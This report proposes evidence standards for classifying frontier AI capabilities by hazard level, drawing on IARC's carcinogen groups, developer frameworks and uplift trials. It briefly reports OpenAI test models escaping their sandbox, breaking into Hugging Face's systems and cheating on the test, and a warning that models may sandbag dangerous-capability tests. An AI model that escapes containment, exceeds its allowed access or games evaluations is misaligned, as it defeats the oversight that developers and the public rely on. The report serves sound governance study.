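# Evidence standards for classifying AI capabilities by hazard level

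## Hazard, risk and strength of evidence

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-protected computer systems, or speeding up AI research until people can no longer follow it. Based on the results, a company assigns the model a hazard level, with a name such as "High" or "Critical", and each level requires its own safeguards. To choose the level, the company must judge how severe a harm each capability would make possible and how well the evidence shows that the model has it. Evidence standards are the rules for deciding which tests count, how much they count for, and what to conclude when they disagree.

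AI developers have so far written rules for weighing evidence mostly in outline, while cancer research has a much fuller set. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has worked since the early 1970s to identify the causes of cancer, and it publishes the rules its experts use to weigh the evidence. Those rules are probably the best available model for doing the same in AI, although some of them do not apply well there.

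### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some circumstances. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is under the actual circumstances. Drain cleaner is a hazard because it can burn skin and cause blindness. It remains a hazard wherever it is kept, but the risk is small in a locked cabinet and much higher on a nursery floor.

An AI model's hazard level reflects the harm its capabilities could cause. Its risk also depends on everything that stands between those capabilities and the harm, including training that makes the model refuse, monitoring of users, limits on access, and the fact that most people don't have a laboratory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, testers try to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model. They use a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable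 settings and with the best supporting software they have. OpenAI assesses the safeguards in a separate report. Better safeguards can therefore greatly reduce the risk without changing the model's hazard level.

In the Preamble to its *Monographs*, the series in which it publishes its evaluations, IARC (2019) argues that a hazard is worth identifying even where the risk looks low, because exposure may be widespread at low levels and has not been documented in many populations. The argument seems even stronger for AI, because a developer can change a model's safeguards in an afternoon and most of them would not protect a stolen copy.

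*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compares thresholds that name a capability with thresholds that name an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. The second kind measures risk directly, but the estimates behind it are too uncertain to use reliably. Most developers therefore set capability thresholds in advance and apply safeguards once they judge that a model has the capability. The Forum acknowledges that good advice may not be enough for a would-be attacker, who would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials, so it treats a crossed biological threshold mainly as a reason for further risk assessment or safeguards.

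### How bad, and how sure

Now suppose the bottle has lost its label and may hold either drain cleaner or water. How badly drain cleaner would burn is a separate question from how sure we are that the bottle holds it. If a drop fizzes on aluminium foil, we can be more certain that the bottle holds drain cleaner, but this doesn't change how badly it would burn.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level, in cybersecurity. Some weeks and several evaluations later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company now believed Astra met that level. Between the two announcements, the evidence had changed, but OpenAI had published no new definition of Critical.

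The same difficulty arose when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2026). The verdict alone does not show how hard it was to reach. In the version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, the company wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

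A classification needs separate scales for hazard and evidence. The hazard level measures the severity of the harm that a capability would make possible. The evidence category measures how strongly the evidence shows that the AI system has the capability.

### What the IARC groups mean

IARC, based in Lyon, has evaluated several hundred agents, according to *Hazard classification of IARC*, a summary by BBEMG, a Belgian research group on electromagnetic fields. An agent can be a chemical, a virus, a type of radiation, or an occupational exposure, such as working as a painter. For each volume of evaluations, IARC convenes a Working Group of experts, who meet for about eight days and try to reach consensus. Specialists with a conflict of interest may share their knowledge but do not take part in the evaluation.

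The experts work with three evidence streams, meaning kinds of evidence that they judge separately before combining them. One stream is studies of cancer in people. Another is experiments on laboratory animals. The remaining stream is mechanistic evidence, which concerns how an agent acts in the body, for instance by damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), in *The IARC Monographs*, explain that the latest revision of the rules put more emphasis on mechanistic evidence and had the experts integrate all three streams in a single step. The result is one of four groups:

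- Group 1, carcinogenic to humans. In the usual case, studies in people have established a causal link, and the experts can exclude with reasonable confidence chance, bias and confounding (some other factor that produces the pattern).
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic to humans. The evidence falls short of Group 1, but as a rule more than one stream supports the finding.
- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic to humans. As a rule only one stream supports it.
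- Group 3, not classifiable. The evidence fits none of the other groups.

IARC states that a Group 3 classification does not mean an agent is safe, and that it often reflects large gaps in the research. Until 2019, IARC also had a fifth group, for agents that probably do not cause cancer. A Working Group can still note in a Group 3 evaluation that an agent is well studied and shows no sign of causing cancer.

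IARC's four groups rank the strength of the evidence, not potency, which is how much cancer an agent causes at a given dose. IARC gives "probably" and "possibly" no numerical meaning, and uses "probably" to mark stronger evidence. Its rules also note that "strong" in "strong mechanistic evidence" does not refer to potency. A weak carcinogen that researchers have studied for decades can therefore be in Group 1, while a far more potent one is in Group 2B because hardly anyone has studied it in people.

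### Why AI needs a second axis

IARC doesn't need a severity scale because it assesses every agent for the same kind of harm, cancer. The harms from AI capabilities vary widely in severity. One capability might help a swindler write better emails, while another might help a trained biologist design a new pathogen. A body that ranked both by strength of evidence alone would probably place the email capability higher, because it is much easier to test. The body therefore needs a grid with hazard levels as rows and evidence categories as columns. The examples in this grid are invented.

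| Harm the capability would make possible | Weak or missing evidence | Suggestive evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: designing a new pathogen that could kill millions | Nobody has tested the model on design tasks | The model does well on design problems on paper | Several independent teams confirm that working designs result |
| Severe: helping a novice make a known agent that could kill thousands | Nobody has tested the model with novices | The model answers experts' laboratory questions well | Novices with the model clearly outperform novices without it, in repeated trials |
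| Limited: writing fraudulent emails | Nobody has tested the emails | Reviewers find the emails convincing | In trials, people fall for the emails more often |

The top left and bottom right corners of the grid show the problem with a single ranking. People can reasonably disagree about whether an untested capability that might kill millions is worse than a proven one that empties some bank accounts, and a single scale would include one answer without showing how it was reached. With the grid, anyone who reads "extreme, weak evidence" knows to ask for better tests.

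The developers' levels grade the severity of a hazard but hardly grade the strength of the evidence for it, whereas IARC's groups grade only the evidence. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgement on all the available evidence, and its framework does not appear to grade how strong a "yes" is.

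Graded verdicts are useful even if safeguards are either on or off, because a company that switches them on as a precaution will respond very differently to the next test result than one that does so because it has proof. Outsiders should be able to tell which reason a company had.

### The three streams in AI

IARC's three streams have rough counterparts in AI. Studies of cancer in people correspond to human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Animal experiments correspond to proxy evaluations, which test the AI system on a stand-in for the harmful task, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of scored problems) or a simulated computer network. Mechanistic evidence corresponds to mechanistic analysis, which examines how a capability arises inside a model or how it would lead to harm, rather than measuring an outcome. The match is loose. Animal studies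 and proxy evaluations both test the real agent or AI system, but animal studies replace the human body and proxy evaluations replace the task. Uplift trials also need harmless stand-ins for the worst tasks, because asking volunteers to build a weapon would be unethical. The Frontier Model Forum similarly matches methods to questions. It recommends uplift studies to test whether a model helps non-experts through laboratory problems, benchmarks to test what the model knows or can do unaided, and red-teaming (experts deliberately probing for dangerous behaviour) to test whether it can come up with or judge ideas for a weapon. It also says that no single evaluation is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that the right combination of evidence is still unclear.

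### Who classifies AI capabilities now

The companies that build AI models mostly set the levels used to classify their capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that also tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. The law has so far left companies to set their own levels. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds, and lets each developer choose them.

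At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside experts may contribute evidence. IARC's conflict-of-interest rules would bar almost all of these people from taking part in evaluating the company's own product.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the company's two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The full framework defines both levels in detail for three areas.

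| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds previously unknown flaws and builds working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention; or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone |
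| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Automates AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

These levels correspond only roughly to severity. High and Critical biological capabilities both exceed the same threshold for severe harm, and they differ mainly in whether the threat is new. OpenAI does expect new threats to be worse, and it associates the Critical biological level with millions of deaths.

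The definitions come from version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, which still seems to be the current text. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the document, some weeks after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a broader approach that would build on the existing framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes new safety reviews at each stage from training to release, but OpenAI does not seem to have issued a new set of levels with it. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

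Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial web version of material from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, defines CB-1. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage and to deploy them.

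Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, on 26 May 2026 in version 3.3 of the policy. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies, paraphrases the change in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. By its account, the old wording was about assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new wording requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. That reads like a higher bar, though ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Anthropic's version history describes it as a revision meant to track the threat more closely, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the policy. Whether the change is a clarification or a revision, a statement that a model "has not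 reached CB-2" is incomplete without the version of the policy.

According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" CB-1. Together with OpenAI's "cannot rule out" and "now believe", this wording forms an informal scale of evidence strength, but neither company seems to have defined the steps.

Level names do not match across companies. In the Microsoft framework that METR excerpts, a model is Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI would rate help for novices with known threats as High. Google DeepMind (2025) instead uses Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

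No independent body appears to classify AI capabilities the way IARC classifies carcinogens, but the heads of two leading companies have recently asked for steps in that direction. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block a release. Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) that OpenAI's leaders want industry-wide limits on capability, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Both were still proposals at the start of December 2026.

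## Stating the claim and the rules of evidence

The claim that AI "helps novices make a pathogen" is too vague to be judged true or false, because "helps" and "make" could cover both planning the work and carrying it out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, cites a study of each. In the first, non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the second, 153 people did practical work in a laboratory, and AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed several stages of it. The results are compatible because the studies tested different tasks, but someone could cite the first to support the claim and the second to dispute it.

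A body that classifies capabilities should write down its claim before it looks at the evidence, and word the claim precisely enough that a result could count against it. It also has to decide who will judge the evidence and what they may look at.

### The parts of a claim

A testable claim names an actor, an outcome, an AI system, a comparison and a size of change.

The actor matters because the same advice can be useless to one person and decisive for another. A virologist doesn't need a chatbot to explain how to keep cells alive, but a student might be stuck on that for a month. The outcome can be the harm itself but will usually be a step towards it, and whoever writes the claim should specify which step.

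The claim should describe the AI system as well as name it. When IARC evaluates a chemical, it gives the registry number, the trade names and any toxic impurities, and it notes where the material researchers tested differs from the material people are exposed to. An AI system's capabilities depend heavily on the tools its model can use. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that web search lets a model do tasks it couldn't do before, and suggests that policymakers decide which tools a model gets during assessment. The claim should also give the model's version and state whether its safeguards are on.

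A model's effect can be measured against people with only the internet or people with existing AI tools, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, and a developer then releases four successive models that raise the success rate to 13%, 17%, 22% and 28%. If the threshold is a 50% improvement on the previous model, none of the four reaches it, although the last one nearly triples the original rate. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, which is a good reason for OpenAI's decision to measure biological help against the tools of 2021. Comparing a model with existing AI is still useful for deciding whether to release it, because the comparison shows how much difference withholding the model would make.

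A claim should also state the size of the change in success rates, because "4.7 times the odds" is easy to misread. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 5% of people succeed without AI, multiplying their odds by 4.7 raises the success rate to about 20%, or four times as high. If 50% succeed without AI, it raises the rate to about 82%, which is less than twice as high. The claim should set minimums for both the risk ratio (the success rate with AI help divided by the rate without it) and the difference in percentage points, since going from one success in a thousand to two doubles the rate but adds only 0.1 percentage points.

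The worry about pathogens might then look like this, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Part | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Novices | People with a biology degree who have never worked with viruses |
| Outcome | Make a pathogen | Produce a harmless stand-in virus within eight weeks, in a laboratory that the researchers provide |
| AI system | AI | One version of one model, with web search, that almost never refuses |
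| Comparison | None | Similar people with the same laboratory and the internet, but no AI model |
| Size of change | Helps | The success rate at least doubles, and rises by at least ten percentage points |

A large trial in which both groups succeeded about equally often would be strong evidence against this claim. Even a clearly positive result would leave gaps. The researchers provided the laboratory, so their trial couldn't show whether a novice would get access to one. They also used a harmless virus, so the panel needs a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the skill carries over to a dangerous virus.

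CSIS also proposes that evaluators record which bottleneck the model removes, what human work and physical obstacles remain, and whether the capability also helps defenders. The bottleneck and the remaining obstacles explain why a result matters, so a panel should publish them alongside the claim. Help for defenders affects how likely the harm is, so it belongs in a risk assessment.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

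A capability claim is about what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to. Whether the model would do it unprompted or against instructions is a question about its tendencies. CSIS notes that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if its user is malicious, and that a disobedient model can be harmless.

A single event can also provide evidence of both capability and tendency. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their isolated test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This is strong evidence of capability because the models did it, and it is evidence of a tendency because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. But while a few successes are enough to show that a model can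 do something, estimating how often it will do it requires many observations under ordinary conditions.

A hazard classification mainly concerns what a model can do. The model's tendencies mostly affect how likely a harm is, although they matter more when the model could cause the harm without a malicious person. Tendencies can also make the evidence about capability unreliable. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), forty experts appointed by the United Nations General Assembly, warns that models may recognise when someone is testing them and could deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities.

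The panel should also distinguish the model from the product that the public uses. "The chatbot refuses to answer" describes the product's safeguards and shows little about the model's capabilities. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI security risks, therefore leaves jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) out of its method for measuring capabilities. Claims about products are worth testing too, but the panel should word and judge them separately.

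### Setting the hazard level

Once the claim is clear, the body has to decide how severe the harm would be. Several published schemes sort AI capabilities into levels, but they measure different things.

CSIS pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder. Each actor starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials or an audience, and AI adds more. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the centrifuges, so a novice remains far below the top of the gate, while a state with a nuclear programme may get noticeably closer. CSIS is explicit that the gate's height represents how hard the outcome is for that actor to reach, not how bad it would be. The picture is very useful for choosing which actor to name in a claim, but not for ranking harms by severity.

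Irregular measures how difficult a task a model can manage. Its testers sort tasks by difficulty, run each several times, and work out the success rate at each level. They then choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and find the difficulty at which the model drops below it. Burden and colleagues do something similar, but with a success rate of 50%, which is traditional in psychological testing. The choice makes a large difference, as these invented results show:

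| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 1% |

The model reaches level 4 if the cut-off is a 10% success rate, but only level 2 if it is 50%. The right cut-off depends on the threat. A hacker who can keep trying without consequences may accept a 10% chance, because ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that fails once may well fail the same way again. Someone whose first mistake would alert the police needs a much higher chance of success on each attempt.

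Irregular keeps this measurement separate from threat modelling, which works out what an attacker would need. Several different combinations of skills may each be enough for an attack. When an AI agent attacks a large company's network without human help, the ability to write deceptive emails is irrelevant on its own. The danger is much greater if the agent also has a basic ability to exploit flaws and move from one machine to another. A panel that classified each skill separately could miss this.

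Burden and colleagues wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. They wanted to determine which models count as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act, so their levels weren't meant to measure danger. They rate each test question by how much it demands of several abilities, such as logical reasoning or searching for information. When they measure one ability, they discard questions that demand more of another. Otherwise, a model that couldn't find the relevant facts might look as if it couldn't reason.

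They would also like each level to reflect the share of people who could answer its questions, such as about one in a thousand at level 3. This is impractical for the highest levels, because confirming that only one person in 100,000 can do something would take roughly 100,000 volunteers. Even a perfect scale of difficulty would be of little use for measuring severity. For example, very few people can prove a new theorem in number theory, but an AI model that could do so would hurt nobody.

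*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring harm. The memo reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened. It defines tiers by expected harm, which combines a harm's likelihood and severity. In its example, society might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second.

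They prefer numerical estimates where possible. Cybersecurity seems the most promising area for this, because criminals will probably use AI against weak systems before strong ones, and existing reporting systems will pick up many of the attacks. Where the numbers would be too uncertain, they recommend describing scenarios, with the full harm as the top tier and partial versions below it. They would use capability levels only where scenarios fail too. They point out that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and can miss dangers when a model is very good at some things and poor at others.

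These tiers measure how much harm to expect, which is what matters most to the public. But because they measure risk, a model's tier could fall when its developer added safeguards. It would also be hard to tell whether a model was in a middle tier because the harm was moderate or because a catastrophe was unlikely.

None of these schemes grades severity alone. A simpler scale for the hazard level would probably work better, based on how many people the harm could kill and how much damage it could do. OpenAI's definition of severe harm already uses deaths and dollars, and Caputo and colleagues suggest the same units. Some harms, such as the loss of fundamental rights, are hard to count this way, so a panel would have to describe an example for each level. The task's difficulty and the actor's resources would stay in the claim, where readers can see them.

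Someone still has to decide whether ten thousand deaths and a ruined power grid belong at the same level. Caputo and colleagues call setting these levels an important political question.

### Who judges the evidence

IARC wants experts on the subject, and most of its Working Group members have published research on the agents under review or on people's exposure to them. IARC doesn't treat this as disqualifying, but it does check for conflicts of interest. Before IARC invites anyone, they fill in a form covering financial interests, jobs, consulting, research funding and relevant public statements. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the participants' names and a summary of their interests so that outsiders can point out anything missing. Nobody may lobby the participants. When the group discusses a study, someone who had no part in it leads the discussion.

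Most of this would work for AI with little change. A panel could have a subgroup for each evidence stream, and another for what various actors can already do. Finding people would be harder, because much of the expertise on the most capable models is inside the companies that build them. Independent testers often depend on those companies for access, which they might lose after a harsh report. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and Dunton (2025), writing about scientific panels in general, recommend using insights from the private sector while avoiding conflicts of interest. IARC's rule for specialists with a conflict of interest is one way to do this. Under a similar rule, an engineer from OpenAI could explain how the company ran a test and then leave the judgement to others.

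Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They serve as individuals, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but that the public has to take its independence on trust. They want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts, and rules for when members must step aside. These seem like minimum requirements for a body whose verdict could delay a product worth billions.

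### Recording disagreement

For IARC, consensus means broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement. If consensus isn't apparent, the chair may poll the members to see how opinion divides. IARC keeps the early drafts private on the grounds that they could mislead readers about what the group eventually agreed.

Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, told reporters that the panel also required broad scientific agreement before including a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). The panel says in its disclaimer that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues argue that this approach hides the disagreements the panel has a mandate to document. They also note that the panel hasn't explained how much agreement counts as consensus.

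Requiring consensus is sensible for a general report, because its writers can leave out whatever they can't agree on, but a classification body has to give a verdict. If it waits for broad agreement that a model is dangerous, readers won't be able to tell a divided panel from one that found nothing. The procedures for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, an international review of research, are a better example to follow. Under these procedures, the writers are asked to explain where and why experts disagree, and the report may note dissenting views.

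A panel on AI capabilities could publish how its members split on the hazard level and, separately, on the evidence category. Members who agree that a capability would be catastrophic may disagree about whether a benchmark shows that the model has it. A better test could settle that disagreement, but it would not resolve a disagreement about how many people the capability could kill.

### Whether secret evidence may count

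IARC generally reviews only studies that are published, or about to be published, in the open scientific literature. It can also use other public documents, such as government reports and doctoral theses, if they are final and detailed enough to judge the work. For some products, including pesticides and medicines, companies may submit unpublished studies through their regulators. These studies must become public by a deadline, with enough information for outsiders to check their quality, their results, and whether the company reported them selectively. IARC has no similar procedure for evidence that stays secret.

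If an AI panel adopted this rule unchanged, it would have to exclude much of the best evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. Evaluators also increasingly keep their test questions private, because a model may memorise published answers during training. Cancer researchers don't have this problem, because publishing the results of an experiment on mice doesn't change how other mice respond in later experiments.

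There are other good reasons for confidentiality. A detailed account of how a model helped people through the hardest steps of making a pathogen would be useful to anyone who wanted to make one. Publication is also slow. IARC announces the agents it will review about a year before a meeting and aims to publish the full volume about nine months after it. By then, an AI developer may have replaced the model. A panel that refused to look at private results would often be unable to reach a conclusion until it was too late.

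The case against secret evidence is that outsiders can't check it. A developer might run ten tests and submit only the four that look reassuring, give the model poor tools, or stop a test early, and outsiders would never know. Developers also have reasons to prefer results below a threshold. Tucker and colleagues criticize the UN panel for warning about companies assessing themselves while relying heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this. Confidentiality could also become a habit, with companies citing danger to withhold results that are merely embarrassing.

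There are good reasons both to disclose an evaluation and to keep it secret, but a panel can avoid much of the conflict by considering each part of the evaluation separately. The test questions may need to stay secret, but the number of questions, the scoring method, the tools the model had and the overall results usually don't. If a government institute holds the questions, a developer can't train on them, even by accident. When the developer holds them, the panel has to take its word that it hasn't done so.

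For unpublished results, members of the panel could read the full records under a confidentiality agreement and ask what IARC asks about unpublished studies. They would also need a list of every relevant test the developer ran, ideally filed before the testing, to check for selective reporting. If the records don't allow a proper check, the panel could still recommend a precaution based on an alarming result, but it shouldn't clear the model based on a reassuring one. A false alarm may lead to a few months of burdensome safeguards, but wrongly clearing a dangerous model could leave it without them.

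The panel should also tell readers how much of the verdict depends on evidence they can't see. For example, "strong evidence, mostly confidential" is more honest than "strong evidence", though less satisfying to read.

### What international bodies do now

The government institutes that test AI models have agreed on some principles for assessing risk. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) calls for assessments that are as transparent as possible and that independent evaluators can reproduce where possible. It allows limits on disclosure for reasons of safety, privacy and commercial interest. It also calls for thresholds, input from many kinds of expert, and repeated assessment before and after release. Each institute may apply these principles in its own way. The statement contains no rule on conflicts of interest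 or on whether a developer's unpublished results may count as evidence.

The UN panel has a broader membership. The United Nations chose its forty members from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two of any nationality. The panel's job is narrower, since it reviews existing research and publishes a report every year, along with shorter briefs on urgent topics, but doesn't set rules or enforce standards. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it couldn't assess a claim in which the actor was an army. Its first report finds that AI is lowering the expertise that terrorists and other non-state groups need to develop and use engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

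Together, the two bodies have much of what is needed to assign models to hazard levels, though neither does so. Some of the institutes can test models directly, and the UN panel can bring together experts from every region. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, written before the panel began work, describes one way to connect them, in which national bodies would make their own assessments and report them to the panel, much as countries already report on epidemic risks to the World Health Organization. The article warns that the quality of such reports can vary widely between countries. For AI capabilities, the institutes would at least have to test the same claim, with the same actor, tools and comparison, before anyone could sensibly combine their results.

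## Judging human uplift trials

A good human uplift trial can show cause and effect more clearly than most of the human studies IARC uses, because researchers can decide at random which volunteers get an AI model. They can do this because using a model for a few weeks doesn't hurt anyone. Cancer researchers can't make half of a group smoke for thirty years, so they mostly have to compare people who chose to smoke with people who didn't, and then work out whether some other difference between the groups explains the cancers.

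Human uplift trials are slow and expensive, and few exist. The results of two studies from February 2026 seem to conflict. In one, a laboratory trial with 153 people, AI made no significant difference. In the other, novices with AI did several times better on computer-based biology problems than novices without it. A panel has to judge how well each team designed its study before it can say whether the results conflict.

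### How a trial isolates the effect of AI

Suppose a survey found that people who use AI in the laboratory finish more experiments than people who don't. AI might be helping them, or the keenest people might be the ones who use it. A trial removes the second explanation by assigning people at random to work with or without AI. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equally keen, clever and experienced, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. Luck can still produce a difference, and statistical tests estimate how big a difference luck alone would likely cause.

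In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend adding a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone. If a model scores 60% by itself and people using it also score 60%, they may just be copying its answers. This condition is easy to add to a written test but hard to add to a laboratory trial, because a language model can't do the physical work.

They measure uplift by the risk ratio, or its equivalent for other kinds of score. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. That seems too quick for a small trial. If 5% of novices could succeed unaided, a control group of twenty would still have a 36% chance of having no successes. One lucky success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite.

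### Checking the design

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes what the researchers call the largest trial of AI help for novices in a physical biology laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. One group had the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had only the internet. The trial illustrates what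 each design check involves.

A panel should first check how participants were randomised and who decided which of them got AI. Researchers who make the assignments themselves may unintentionally give AI to the more promising people. At Active Site, an independent statistician assigned participants using publicly recorded random numbers, so outsiders can verify the assignments. The panel should also check who dropped out. If participants leave when AI doesn't help them and the researchers leave them out of the analysis, the remaining AI users will look unusually successful. Hong and colleagues kept all 153 people in their main analysis. Thirteen people with AI and twelve without it left early or missed too many sessions, so dropouts don't seem to have biased the comparison.

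Whoever scores the results shouldn't know which group a participant was in, because a scorer who expects AI to help may be generous with borderline work. At Active Site, participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two coordinators who took no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the groups together. The researchers also wrote their analysis before learning who had AI. This mattered because they lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the trial, having given participants too little DNA to make the original one realistic. If they had known the groups, they could have chosen a threshold that favoured one of them. Participants can't be blinded, because they always know whether they have AI. Some people in the control group may have tried less hard because they felt they had missed out.

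The control group also has to stay free of AI, which is getting harder as companies build it into search engines. If people in the control group secretly use AI, the trial will understate AI's effect. Active Site blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on its network. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI to study, and leaving them out didn't change any conclusions. The team also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read forums but not post on them. A novice outside the trial could ask a stranger on a forum or a friend who works in a laboratory, so the trial may make AI look more useful than it would be to someone who can get help from people.

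Participants should resemble the actor in the claim. Those in Active Site's trial were mostly undergraduates from around Boston, and about half studied biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. The 127 who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, against a norm of 100. They are reasonable stand-ins for a bright student with bad intentions, but not for a trained biologist or a well-funded group. Motivation is harder to imitate, because someone planning an attack might persist for years at a task that a paid volunteer would abandon. Average results can also hide large gains by a few people. Vaccaro and colleagues note that for malicious tasks the important measure is how much the most determined users gain, whereas most research on people working with AI measures the typical user.

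Participants also need training in using the AI. Everyone in Active Site's trial received four hours of training before the draw, which may not have been enough. Some people hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though sending a photograph of sick cells is much easier than describing them. But heavier users weren't significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The panel should also check whether refusals or poor tools could have limited the AI's help. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

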